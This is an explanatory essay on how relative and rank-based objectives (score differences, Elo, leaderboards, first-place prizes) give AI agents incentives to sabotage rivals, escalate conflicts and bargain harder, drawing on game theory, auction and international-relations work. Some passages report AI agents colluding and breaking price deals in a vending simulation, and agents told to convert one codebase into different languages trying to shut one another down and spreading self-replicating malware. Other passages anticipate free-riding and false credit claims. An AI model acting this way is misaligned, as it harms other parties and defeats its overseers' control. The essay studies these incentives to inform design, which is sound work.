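# Relative-performance and rank-based objectives in multi-agent AI training

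## Absolute and relative objectives, and where they enter the training of AI agents

Developers of AI agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) can reward an agent for how well it does, or for how much better it does than other agents. A program that controls a building's heating learns from the fuel bill, which does not depend on the building next door. A chess program learns from wins, which depend on how well it plays compared with its opponent. When the reward is based on a comparison, an agent can increase it either by doing better itself or by making its rival do worse.

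Suppose two selling agents, A and B, each earn 10, and either can spend 1 to destroy 3 of the other's earnings, for example by flooding its suppliers with fake orders. Whether A should do this depends on how its owner scores it. If the score is A's own earnings, A should refrain, because sabotage would reduce them from 10 to 9. If the score is A's earnings minus B's, A should sabotage B, because that leaves A with 9 and B with 7, raising the difference from 0 to 2. If only the order of finish counts, A should also sabotage B, because it then finishes first instead of tying.

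B has the same option, which makes four possible outcomes.

| A's choice | B's choice | A earns | B earns | Difference, for A | A's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | Refrain | 10 | 10 | 0 | Tie |
| Sabotage | Refrain | 9 | 7 | +2 | First |
| Refrain | Sabotage | 7 | 9 | −2 | Second |
| Sabotage | Sabotage | 6 | 6 | 0 | Tie |

Suppose each seller is scored on the difference between its earnings and the other's. Sabotage then raises A's score by two points whatever B does, from 0 to +2 if B refrains and from −2 to 0 if B sabotages. The same is true for B, so both sabotage and end with 6 each, and neither is ahead, just as when they had 10 each. If each seller is scored on its own earnings instead, refraining is better whatever the other does (10 instead of 9, or 7 instead of 6), and both keep their 10.

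An **absolute objective** depends only on the agent's own result. A **relative objective** can rise when another agent's result falls, other things equal. One example is the difference in earnings. Another is a **rank objective**, which counts only the order of finish. These two can reward different actions. Suppose A earns 10 and B earns 20, and sabotage by A would change these to 9 and 17. Sabotage would improve A's difference by 2, but A would still finish second, so a rank objective would give A no reason to do it.

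A game is **zero-sum** if the players' payoffs add up to zero for every combination of strategies, so that whatever one side gains the other loses (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). The sellers' earnings add up to 20, 16 or 12 depending on who sabotages whom, so the game is not zero-sum if each seller's payoff is its own earnings. It becomes zero-sum if each seller's payoff is the difference between its earnings and the other's, because A's +2 is then B's −2. A relative score can therefore make a game zero-sum when it was not before.

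An absolute objective does not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose that A's sabotage also sends some of B's customers to A, and that they bring in 2. A then ends with 11 instead of 10, so a seller that maximises only its own earnings will sabotage B too.

### How training gives an agent an objective

Most of the agents discussed here learn by reinforcement learning, a family of methods for making decisions in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that follows a **policy**, a rule that turns its current state into an action, and a **reward** function that assigns a number to each action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. This setup requires only one agent. If there is a second, the first agent's reward may depend on what the second does, and the developer has to decide whether to include the second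 agent's result in the first agent's score.

In **self-play**, an agent trains in matches against current or earlier copies of itself. Murphy explains that this is convenient in a symmetric zero-sum game such as chess because the opponent can run the same policy with the board turned round, and the learner can treat that opponent as part of its environment, so ordinary single-agent methods apply. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level, learned this way.

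**Population training** means training many agents together, copying the better ones and discarding the worse. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80 agents in their reinforcement-learning experiments. In one version, they periodically ranked all the agents by recent reward. An agent in the bottom 20% copied the network weights and training settings of one in the top 20%, changed the settings slightly at random, and continued learning.

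### Interference, escalation and spite

**Interference** is any action that lowers another agent's result, whether or not it raises one's own. It includes sabotage, but also accepted moves such as taking an opponent's queen in chess. **Costly escalation**, a narrower term, means raising the stakes or force of a contest so that the parties together end with less than an available settlement would give them. An example is two sellers whose contest leaves them with 6 each when they could have left each other alone and had 10 each.

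**Spite** concerns what an agent values. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, call an agent spiteful if it has an intrinsic motive, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what other agents want. An agent that punishes a cheat because punishment deters cheating does not qualify. Nor does seller A, merely because it sabotages B when the difference is its score. It pays 1 to destroy 3 because the score returns a profit of 2 on the deal. Change the score to own earnings, give the agent time to adjust, and a seller of that sort stops. A spiteful one goes on paying. (From the outside, a habit left over from earlier training could look much the same, which makes the test harder to run than to state.)

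*ROTATE* (2025), a paper on training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, makes a similar separation. It defines sabotage as a property of an objective rather than of a policy, on the grounds that the word suggests intent and the intent lies in the objective. Under this definition, an objective incentivises sabotage if a teammate can score higher by becoming incompetent partway through, which lowers the return that any partner could still obtain. The same distinction is useful when agents are rivals. If one agent harms another, the first thing to check is what the harmful agent's score rewarded.

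Macé and colleagues worry that rewarding agents for harming others could still lead to agents that prefer harm. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, then harming the rest raises an agent's chance of being kept, and a preference for harm becomes a direct proxy for reward. An agent with this preference would also see less downside in conflict, since it would count the other side's losses as gains. They argue that training might select for this preference, but their essay offers no experiment to show that it does.

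### Five places where a comparison can enter

A comparison between agents can enter at five places: the rules of the game, the reward given in training, the choice of which agents survive, the public evaluation, and the instructions given in deployment. An agent's objective can be absolute at one of these and relative at another, so calling the agent "competitively trained" is not specific enough.

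DeepMind combined absolute and relative objectives when it trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game inside the video game Quake III Arena. The rules are relative, since the team with more captures after five minutes wins. But in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) found that agents learned nothing when the only signal was the result of the match, which arrives once, after thousands of actions. So they had each agent learn from the points that its own player received for events such as capturing a flag. Selection among the agents was relative. At intervals, the trainers compared an agent with another from the population of 30 and estimated its chance of winning from their Elo ratings, which predict the result of a match from earlier results. If its chance was too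 low, it copied the better agent. The evaluation was also relative, a tournament scored by Elo that included scripted bots and 40 human players.

When an agent copied a better one, it also copied that agent's table of how much each event was worth, with small random changes. Over many rounds, selection for winning changed these values. The reward was still a function of the agent's own points, but comparisons between agents had shaped that function.

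In the simpler 2017 population experiments on Atari games, each agent played its own copy of the game and learned from its own score. Rank determined only which agents survived. Agents could not affect one another, so none could improve its rank by sabotaging the others.

The mismatch can also occur in reverse, when the game is cooperative but the training reward is hostile. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) consider a trainer who tries to toughen an agent for a cooperative game by pairing it with an adversary trained to minimise the agent's reward. In their small example, the adversary has a move that leaves the agent with −1 whatever the agent does. The adversary always plays that move, which gives the agent poor practice for cooperation. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the adversary acts against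 its own incentive in the underlying game.

Developers often use comparisons to build the score that a language model is trained to increase. People look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. As Murphy describes the method, developers then fit a reward model, a second model that assigns each answer a number, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer people will choose. They then train the language model to raise the number for its own answer without comparing it to another model's, so lowering the other model's number would not increase its reward.

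A more troublesome scheme would give several agents a shared task and reward each for its apparent contribution. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects this to encourage agents to free-ride, claim credit falsely, and obscure their work so that others cannot steal it. He presents the scheme as a future possibility, noting that public information shows only that laboratories train subagents, which work under an orchestrating agent.

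Selection continues after training, because developers and users discard and replace models according to how they perform once deployed (Hammond et al., 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*). When they choose models by performance relative to other agents, one agent's loss is another's gain. Hammond and colleagues think this pressure would plausibly favour conflict-prone traits, as evolution may have done in humans.

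Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The headline score is averaged over five runs and doesn't depend on any other agent's result. But the scores go on a public leaderboard, and a developer who wants to top it has a rank objective even if the agent has none. In a competitive variant, three models ran rival machines on the same street and could take sales from one another. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, at $11,182. Sharing a market doesn't by itself give agents a relative objective, since the winner's figure here is still a plain balance.

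Instructions are the last point at which a relative objective can enter. An owner can tell a selling agent to earn as much as possible or to beat the shop across the road, without retraining it. Instructions can also put agents in conflict without comparing their performance. Anderson recounts an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which Claude agents sharing a codebase were each told to convert it to a different programming language. Each instruction was absolute, but the agents could not all succeed. They tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. Conflict between deployed agents is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that anyone gave them a relative objective.

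### Whose costs count

When both sellers sabotage, 8 units of earnings disappear. If each agent's score is the difference between its own earnings and the other's, both agents score 0 before and after the sabotage. This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen, because scores in a zero-sum game add up to zero at every outcome. Someone who looked only at the agents' rewards would therefore never find a loss, however much the two destroyed.

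The usual definition of conflict has the same problem. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a setting where interests partly overlap, meaning that some agent could do better without another doing worse. If the sellers' payoffs are their earnings, every row of the table except the first is conflict, because both would be better off at 10 each. But all four rows lie on the frontier when payoffs are differences in earnings, so the definition no longer identifies the lost earnings as conflict.

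The sensible unit is the payoff of the **principals**, the people or organisations for whom the agents act. The same mutual sabotage by the two sellers can affect principals differently. If two shopkeepers own the sellers, each loses 4. If one company owns both, it loses 8. If the shop is a simulation that a developer runs for training, no one loses any earnings, and the developer may want the agents to fight as hard as they can for practice.

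However, some principals do want to be ahead. A shopkeeper who hopes to drive the other out of business may consider B's loss worthwhile. In that case, an agent that tries to maximize the difference between their payoffs does what its owner wants, though the other shopkeeper still loses money.

People outside the contest also have a stake. Vending Times reported that in the vending competition, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. With real machines, breaking such a deal could lower margins for all the owners, but it would also make drinks cheaper for their customers.

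## Why an agent that wants to stay ahead will pay to harm a rival

The owner of a selling agent may care a great deal about its earnings and only a little about its lead over the shop across the road. To cover such mixed cases, write the agent's score as

score = own payoff − α × rival's payoff

The **weight on the rival's payoff**, α (alpha), is how many units of its own payoff the agent would give up to lower the rival's by one unit. At α = 0 the objective is the agent's own payoff, and at α = 1 it is the agent's payoff minus the rival's.

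Suppose the agent can destroy h units of the rival's payoff by giving up c units of its own. Its score falls by c and rises by αh, so it gains overall whenever α is greater than c/h. Each of the two sellers could give up 1 unit to destroy 3 of the other's, so the threshold for both is one third. A seller with α = 0.2 would lose 0.4 points by sabotaging the other, and a seller with α = 0.5 would gain 0.5.

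Whether an agent harms its rivals depends on the available means of harm as well as on its objective. An agent with α = 0.05 will leave its rivals alone as long as every way of hurting them requires giving up more than a twentieth of the damage in its own payoff. If it then discovers a way to reduce a rival's payoff by 30 by giving up 1 of its own, it will use it, although its objective has not changed. Good behaviour in a test where harming a rival requires a large sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave when the sacrifice is small.

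Even when α is high, two sellers both do better under a truce as long as α is below 1. With α = 0.5, they score 5 each if they leave each other alone and 3 each if they sabotage each other. Each is still tempted to sabotage, but they might keep a truce if they met repeatedly or could sign a binding agreement. With α = 1, both score 0 either way, so neither gains anything from a truce.

### Threats that need no reputation

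Suppose seller A demands money from seller B and threatens to flood B's suppliers with fake orders if it doesn't hand the money over. If B refuses, A must decide whether to spend 1 to destroy 3. When α = 0, carrying out the threat only loses A money, so B can safely refuse if it knows this. A could still make the threat believable if it had a reputation to protect with other sellers or could commit in advance to carrying it out. When α is above one third, A needs neither, because the sabotage raises its score. In general, the threat is credible without either when α > c/h, the same condition under which harming B raises A's score.

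Sabotage would still raise A's score after B had paid. B can therefore believe A's threat but has little reason to pay for a promise that A would gain by breaking. An enforceable contract would solve this. If both sellers have α = 0.5, A would agree to refrain for any payment above 0.33, and B would pay up to 1.67 to be left alone. A's relative objective could therefore earn it money that an absolute objective would not have, because its threat would not have been credible.

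Macé and colleagues suggest that training might select for spite because other agents may give in more often to an agent they believe will accept large losses in a conflict. But the researchers doubt that other agents would respond much to a change in an AI's spitefulness, since those agents may not know its preferences or may have already committed to a course of action. In that case, the spiteful agent would end up in conflicts without gaining concessions.

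### A narrower range of acceptable deals

Most conflicts of interest have a possible settlement, so it matters how a relative objective affects bargaining. Suppose two agents can divide a pie of 100 by agreement or fight for all of it. Agent 1 wins the fight with probability p, and the agents lose c1 and c2 respectively by fighting. Assume both have the same α and care only about expected scores.

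If they agree that agent 1 gets x, its score is x − α(100 − x). If they fight, its expected score is

100p − c1 − α[100(1 − p) − c2]

Agent 1 prefers the deal when x is at least 100p − (c1 − αc2)/(1 + α). The same calculation for agent 2 shows that it prefers the deal when x is at most 100p + (c2 − αc1)/(1 + α). Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the width of the range that both prefer to fighting:

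(c1 + c2)(1 − α)/(1 + α)

With even odds and costs of 10 each, the limits are as follows.

| α | Least that agent 1 accepts | Most that agent 2 concedes | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 44 | 56 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.75 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The range shrinks for two reasons. Each agent counts part of the other's losses from fighting as a gain, which offsets some of its own losses. Conceding a unit also lowers an agent's score by 1 + α instead of 1, because the unit goes to the rival.

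A narrow range doesn't produce a fight by itself. Two agents with α = 0.9 who knew each other's costs and agreed about the odds could still settle near 50. But they seldom know these things exactly. Suppose each agent overrates its own chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Agent 1 now wants 5 more than before and agent 2 will concede 5 less, which narrows the range by 10. Agents with absolute objectives (α = 0) still have a range of 10 left. With α = 0.5 the range was only 6.7 to begin with, so no division satisfies both agents and they fight. At α = 1 any shared overconfidence leads to a fight.

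A relative objective also makes hard bargaining a better gamble. Macé and colleagues trace damaging conflict to a trade-off that agents make when they don't know what the other side will accept. A higher demand brings more if it succeeds but makes a fight more likely. With α = 0, demanding one more unit adds 1 to agent 1's score if agent 2 accepts, and a fight leaves agent 1 at most 20 points below the best deal it could have had. With α = 0.5, the extra unit adds 1.5 and a fight leaves agent 1 at most 10 points below that deal, so we should expect it to demand more.

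Suppose agent 1 has a relative objective (α = 1) and agent 2 has an absolute one (α = 0). Agent 1 now refuses anything below 50, while agent 2 will still concede up to 60. The range of deals both will accept is half as wide as it was when both had absolute objectives, and the remaining half favours agent 1. If agent 2 knows agent 1's objective, agent 2's owner gets a worse deal. If it doesn't know and offers 45, which an agent with an absolute objective would have accepted, they fight.

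### More rivals, and the problem of who pays

With more than two agents, the result depends on whom an agent compares itself with. Suppose there are n agents and each subtracts α times the average payoff of the others from its own. Destroying h of one rival's payoff lowers that average by h/(n − 1), which adds αh/(n − 1) to the agent's score. If the agent gives up c to do this, it comes out ahead only if α is greater than (n − 1)c/h. For example, suppose sellers score themselves on their profit minus the average profit of the others (α = 1), and each can still spend 1 to destroy 3. With two sellers, sabotage gains 2 points. With three it gains half a point, with four it breaks even, and with eleven it loses 0.7.

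This limits the argument, but there are exceptions. If all the rivals buy from the same supplier and an attack on that supplier takes 3 from each of them, their average falls by 3 however many rivals there are. An agent told to beat one named competitor has the same incentive as in the two-agent case, even if the market has many other competitors.

Harming a leader also raises the problem of who should pay for it. Suppose there are five sellers with α = 1, and any of the four behind can spend 2 to destroy 6 of the leader's earnings. The attacker loses half a point, since its rivals' average earnings fall by only 1.5. The other three gain 2 points each without spending anything, 1.5 from the leader's loss and 0.5 from the attacker's expense. So each would prefer that one of the others attack. If the four split the bill, paying 0.5 each, all of them would gain about 1.4 points.

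They would need an alliance, which isn't easy to form among agents whose gains come at one another's expense. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied this with simple three-player games. They fixed one player's strategy and checked whether the other two faced a social dilemma, in which both would do better by cooperating but greed or fear gives at least one of them a reason not to. They found such a dilemma in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated symmetric games with two actions per player.

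Hughes and colleagues then trained agents by reinforcement learning on a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour and on each turn must give one to another player or throw it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end gets a payoff of 1, and players who tie for first share it. Two players who swapped chips would share the payoff and leave the third with nothing, but each would do better by taking a gift and giving nothing back. The agents learned to throw away all their chips, so all three tied and got a third each. When they replaced one agent with a program that always returned gifts, another agent learned to give to it, and the two tied for first.

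Contracts had a similar effect. Two agents that could make binding agreements to exchange chips consistently shut out a third that couldn't. When all three could make them, they competed to be in the winning pair. Agents also learned to form pairs when they could break a contract and take a penalty, though they gave fewer gifts than under binding contracts.

Having more rivals weakens each agent's incentive to attack, but some agents still have an incentive to form alliances. In Gifting, the allies help each other and never touch the third player's chips, yet the third player's payoff falls from a third to zero because the prize depends on who has the most. Cooperation among some agents therefore does not show that their objectives are harmless to the rest.

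### The same dispute about states

Around the end of the Cold War, political scientists had a very similar debate over whether states care about what they gain from an agreement or about whether their partner gains more.

Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states care about the gap because a partner may later become an enemy. He wrote a state's utility as its own payoff minus k times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds it, with k larger for a likely adversary than for a close ally. Dividing by 1 + k gives the formula used here, with α = k/(1 + k). A state with k = 1 has an α of 0.5, and α approaches 1 only as k becomes very large. Grieco's main evidence came from American and European dealings over the trade codes of the Tokyo Round in the 1970s. He thought fear of the partner's larger gains explained some failures to cooperate there better than fear of cheating did.

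His argument is strongest for lopsided deals. An agreement that brings one state 2 and its partner 5 is worth −0.5 to the first if its α is 0.5, so it should refuse. But if the partner gives the first state 1 of its 5, the split becomes 3 and 4, and both states prefer the agreement to nothing. An equal split of any gain benefits both states as long as α is below 1. Grieco accepted that states could use such compensation to keep their gains in balance. His formula therefore predicts that states will bargain harder over shares, but will refuse to cooperate only where they can't adjust those shares.

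Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the problem was overstated. He agreed that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states and can turn their situation into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to defect although both would be better off cooperating. But he found that this concern mattered much less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two states. In the lopsided deal above, a state that compares itself with the average of nine others counts its partner's gain of 5 as a loss of only about 0.3, so it accepts. It may have another reason to accept, since both partners pull ahead of the states outside the agreement. The loss is this small only when there are many rivals that count about equally, and Snidal allowed that relative gains could still shape who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate.

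Robert Powell, also in 1991, questioned where the concern with relative gains comes from. In his model, states want only absolute gains, but a state that gains more now may be able to use the advantage to attack later. If states would lose little enough by fighting that attack is a real option, each has to worry about its partner gaining more, and cooperation breaks down. The same states with the same preferences can cooperate when they would lose too much in a war for it to be worth fighting.

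Powell's point matters most for designing AI agents. Grieco's states resemble an agent whose score contains an α, while Powell's resemble an agent with an absolute score in a setting where falling behind is dangerous, for instance because the leader can buy up the only supplier. Such an agent may harm rivals now to protect its own later earnings. Taking the comparison out of its score would not stop it, but changing what the leader can do with its lead might.

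### Bidding to make a rival pay

Computer scientists have studied the α formula in most detail for auctions. Brandt and Weiß (2001), in *Antisocial Agents and Vickrey Auctions*, considered software agents that want to reduce their competitors' profit as well as raise their own. According to Sharma and Sandholm (2010), this work began the game-theoretic analysis of spiteful bidding. "Spiteful" in this literature is broader than "spite" here, and covers any bidder with α above 0, including one with a business reason for harming a rival. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2005), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, give the example of a closed market, where a competitor's loss is likely to become the bidder's gain later.

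In a Vickrey (second-price) auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder that cares only about its own profit can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to it. Bidding higher changes the result only when the bidder wins at a price above that value. Brandt and Weiß showed that bidding this way is not optimal for their antisocial agents, and they designed a strategy for repeated auctions that inflicts losses on the other bidders to do better relative to the group.

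In a second-price auction, the losing bid sets the winner's price, so a bidder can reduce a rival's profit by bidding higher. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, work through a case with two bidders. Suppose each bidder's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the rival bids its true value. A bidder with α = 1, which values a dollar lost by its rival as much as a dollar gained for itself, should then bid halfway between its own value and $100. If the item is worth $40 to it, it should bid $70.

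The extra $30 has different effects depending on the rival's value.

- If the rival values the item at less than $40, nothing changes, since the bidder would have won anyway at the same price.
- If the rival's value is between $40 and $70, the bidder now wins at a price above $40 and takes a loss.
- If the rival's value is above $70, the rival still wins but pays $70 instead of $40.

On average, the bidder's own profit falls from $8.00 to $3.50, and the rival's falls from $18.00 to $4.50. The bidder gives up $4.50 to cost its rival $13.50, which happens to be the same one-to-three ratio as in the sellers' case. Of the $18.00 the two bidders lose, $13.50 goes to the auctioneer. The other $4.50 goes to no one, because the bidder that values the item less sometimes wins it.

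A bidder with α below one third would not go as high as $70, but it would still overbid a little. Raising the bid from $40 to $41 costs almost nothing, since the bidder loses money only if the rival's value falls between those two amounts, and then it overpays by less than a dollar. The rival pays a dollar more whenever its value is above $41. The ratio of cost to harm is close to zero for the first small increase, so any positive α is enough to justify it. Morgan and colleagues find overbidding for every positive α in second-price auctions when all bidders share the same weight. Overbidding also occurs in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, in the sense that bidders shade their bids less than they otherwise would.

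When both bidders have α = 1 and each expects the other to overbid, a bidder who values the item at $40 bids $60 instead of $70. The item now goes to whoever values it more, so no value is lost. But the formulas from Brandt and colleagues imply that each bidder's average profit falls from about $16.70 under honest bidding to about $5.60, with the auctioneer taking the difference. In a first-price auction, it falls only to about $11.10. This fits their result that a second-price auction brings in more than a first-price one unless all the bidders are purely self-interested or care only about others' losses.

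Extra bidders don't weaken the effect here the way extra sellers did. Brandt and colleagues found that equilibrium bids in the second-price auction do not depend on the number of bidders. In the model of Morgan and colleagues, a loser compares itself with the winner at full weight, and its bid can hurt the winner only if it is the second highest, when it sets the whole price. In an ascending English auction, by contrast, a bidder that drops out while three or more remain won't set the final price, so it has no reason to stay in past its own value. Morgan and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which overbidding starts only when two bidders are left.

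These results come from theory, and the evidence from human bidders is harder to interpret. People in laboratory auctions bid more than the standard theory predicts, but Morgan and colleagues prove that spiteful and risk-averse bidders can behave identically in a first-price auction, so aggressive bids there aren't enough to identify the motive. They suggest comparing the same person's bids across auction types, or against people and against machines. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* studies auctions in which bidders know one another's values. The model predicts that the bidder with the lower value will overbid to raise the other's price, and that the bidder with the higher value will bid low in return, which risks leaving the overbidder with an unprofitable purchase. The paper's experiments broadly matched these predictions. An AI agent's motive is easier to check, at least when the developer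 can look up what the score rewarded.

### Escalation in the dollar auction

Players bid only once in a Vickrey auction, but in the dollar auction, which Martin Shubik described in 1971, they can keep raising their bids. Two players take turns bidding for a dollar. The higher bidder gets it, but both must pay what they bid. A player who has bid 5 cents and faces a bid of 10 can either lose the 5 cents for certain or raise to 15 and hope to win the dollar. The same reasoning applies at every later stage, even after the bids pass a dollar. In experiments with people, the winning bid is often considerably more than a dollar.

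Barry O'Neill showed in 1986 that two players who care only about their own profit, and know each other's budgets, need not fall into this trap. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two players with $2.50 each and bids in steps of 5 cents. The first player should bid 60 cents and the second should pass. If the second player instead bid anything up to $1.50, the first would raise its bid to $1.55, adding 95 cents to win a dollar. The second player could then win only by bidding its whole $2.50, at least a dollar more than its previous bid. The first player would give up at once only if the second answered the 60 cents with $1.55 or more, which is too much to pay for a dollar.

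A bid of $1.55 isn't too much for a player that wants to be ahead. If the second player passes, it ends with nothing and the opener gains 40 cents. If it bids $1.55, it loses 55 cents, but the opener gives up and loses 60. The second player gives up 55 cents to reduce its rival's payoff by a dollar, so the bid is worthwhile for any α above 0.55. The players' combined payoff falls from a gain of 40 cents to a loss of $1.15.

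With α = 1, the bidding can go much higher. The second player could instead reply with 65 cents, wait for the opener to jump to $1.55, and then bid its whole $2.50, which the opener can't beat. Together they have paid $4.05 for a dollar, with the second player losing $1.50 and the opener $1.55. The second player is 5 cents ahead, as it was after the shorter contest, so it is indifferent to the extra $1.90 in combined losses. If α is above 1, it strictly prefers the longer contest.

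This depends on an opener that follows O'Neill's strategy without suspecting what kind of opponent it has. In *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2017) instead let both players know each other's α. If both weights are below 1, the auction usually ends after a single bid. If both are 1 or more, the players escalate until one has bid its whole budget and the other has stopped a dollar short of it. With budgets of $2.50 each, both lose $1.50. So players who want badly enough to be ahead can escalate even when they know what kind of opponent they face. Escalation doesn't require a relative objective either, since Wolfgang Leininger and Gabrielle Demange had already shown that players who want only profit may escalate if they choose their bids at random or are unsure of each other's strength.

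Owners can have a financial reason to choose relative objectives. When a player with α of at least 1 faces one that cares only about its own profit, and both know each other's objectives, the profit-seeker does best to stay out, and the other player gets the dollar for 5 cents. An owner who wants only money could therefore do well by giving its agent a relative objective and making sure the rival's owner knows about it, provided that the rival's owner has not done the same.

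## What Elo ratings, rankings and leaderboards reward

With a fixed α, an agent gains a little from every unit its rival loses. In a contest that ends in a win, a draw or a loss, it gains only if the rival's loss changes the result. Suppose seller A has earned 10, seller B has earned 12, and whoever has more at the end of the day wins. A can still spend 1 to destroy 3 of B's earnings, as often as it likes. Doing so once leaves them level at 9, and doing so twice puts A ahead by 8 to 6. A third attack would make it 7 to 3, which is still only a win. A seller that just wants to win therefore has reason to attack only until it is ahead, while one scored on the difference in earnings would continue, because each attack adds 2 to its score.

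### How an Elo rating moves

Developers often turn the results of many matches into Elo ratings, a method that Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how a match will go. If the players' ratings are R_A and R_B, then A's expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

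After the match, A's rating moves in proportion to the gap between its actual score, S_A, and this expectation:

new R_A = old R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

The constant K sets how far one match can move a rating. If K is 32 and an agent rated 1600 plays one rated 1500, the higher-rated agent's expected score is 0.64. A win raises its rating by 32 × 0.36, or 11.5 points, a draw lowers it by 4.5, and a loss lowers it by 20.5.

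If the ratings are accurate, these gains and losses cancel out on average. The favourite's rating rises on average only if it wins more often than the rating predicts, and each extra percentage point of winning chance adds an average of 0.32 rating points. An agent that maximises its rating therefore maximises its chance of winning.

When two agents have the same K, one gains as many rating points as the other loses. Chess federations give newcomers a larger K, so the exchange there isn't always equal. In a fixed pool of agents with one K, the average rating never changes, however well or badly they all play. Two equally rated sellers draw whether they leave each other alone or sabotage each other, so neither rating changes.

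The formula also leaves out the margin of victory and what the winner spent. If two selling agents compete to serve the most customers, one could win by selling every drink below cost. Its rating would rise by the usual amount, and its owner would bear the loss. Unless the match's scoring counts expenses, an agent can raise its rating through any spending that secures the win. This matters wherever developers use Elo, including in some evaluations of cooperation.

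An agent that can choose its opponents can also raise its rating by picking overrated ones. If the opponent rated 1500 really plays like a 1400, the favourite's true chance is 76%, and it can expect to gain 3.8 points per game without playing any better. On chess sites that let players pick their opponents, some look for newcomers with inflated ratings, while others protect a high rating by not playing. Wizards of the Coast dropped Elo for its card game *Magic: The Gathering* because players were avoiding games. Trainers can prevent both tactics by arranging the matches themselves.

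### A rating, a place and a prize

A rating rewards an agent for beating its own opponents, but its place on a leaderboard also depends on matches between other agents. Suppose agent A has a rating of 1600, B has 1610 and C has 1500, and the only match left is between B and C. A's rating can't change, but if C wins, B falls to about 1589 and A takes the lead. If A wants a high place rather than just a high rating, it would gain by helping C, perhaps by sharing a record of B's past mistakes.

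An agent can act on this incentive only in some tests. In the main version of Vending-Bench 2 it can't, because each agent runs its business alone. In the competitive version, an agent told to finish first could try to take sales from whichever rival was ahead.

A prize for first place directs effort at the nearest rivals. When each of eleven sellers compared itself with the average of the others, sabotaging one rival was a losing move. But if only first place wins a prize, and B has 11, A has 10 and the other nine have 5 each, A can spend 1 to bring B down to 8 and then lead with 9. The presence of the other nine doesn't weaken this incentive, and A would gain nothing by attacking them. But if they can't catch up, they have little reason to keep competing for themselves, and they might sell their help to A or B.

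### Gambling from behind

An agent that is behind may also take risks that lower its expected score. Suppose it is 4 points behind with one round left, and its rival's score will not change. It can take a certain 3 points or a gamble that gains 10 points with probability 0.25 and loses 5 otherwise.

The gamble loses 1.25 points on average, 4.25 points worse than the safe option. But the safe option guarantees that the agent loses by 1 point, while the gamble puts it 6 points ahead a quarter of the time. If only winning counts, the agent should gamble. Against an equally rated opponent, with K = 32, playing safe lowers the agent's Elo rating by 16, while gambling lowers it by 8 on average.

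This comes from the all-or-nothing prize, not from comparison alone. An agent scored on the difference in points would take the safe 3, because the gamble widens the expected gap from 1 point to 5.25. An agent with an absolute objective would also take the safe 3.

The leader has the opposite incentive. Suppose it is 4 points ahead and can either keep its current score or take an even chance of gaining 10 points or losing 5. The gamble gains 2.5 points on average, but it would turn a certain win into an even chance of defeat, so the leader should refuse it, even though an owner who cared about points would want it to accept.

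The same thing can happen in war. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke described in 1994 how a leader who expects to lose office after any defeat may prolong a failing war in the hope of a reversal, since a worse defeat carries no greater penalty.

Rank-based objectives also make bargaining harder. Suppose the two agents in the earlier example, who are dividing a pie of 100, each care only about getting more than the other, and an equal split counts as half a win. If they fight, the stronger wins with probability 0.7. It will refuse an equal split because 0.7 is better than 0.5. The weaker will refuse anything less than an equal split because a 30% chance of winning is better than none. No division satisfies both, even though they agree on the odds. With α = 1, there was still one division that both could accept. Here they could only agree to a lottery that the stronger agent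 wins with probability 0.7, and since neither counts the losses from fighting, they would be indifferent between the lottery and fighting.

### How tit-for-tat can come first or last

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on whether players are scored by total points or by wins. In each round, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player using **tit-for-tat** cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

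Let two tit-for-tat players and one constant defector play one another for 10 rounds each.

| Match | Points | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| First tit-for-tat v. second tit-for-tat | 30–30 | Draw |
| First tit-for-tat v. defector | 9–14 | Defector |
| Second tit-for-tat v. defector | 9–14 | Defector |

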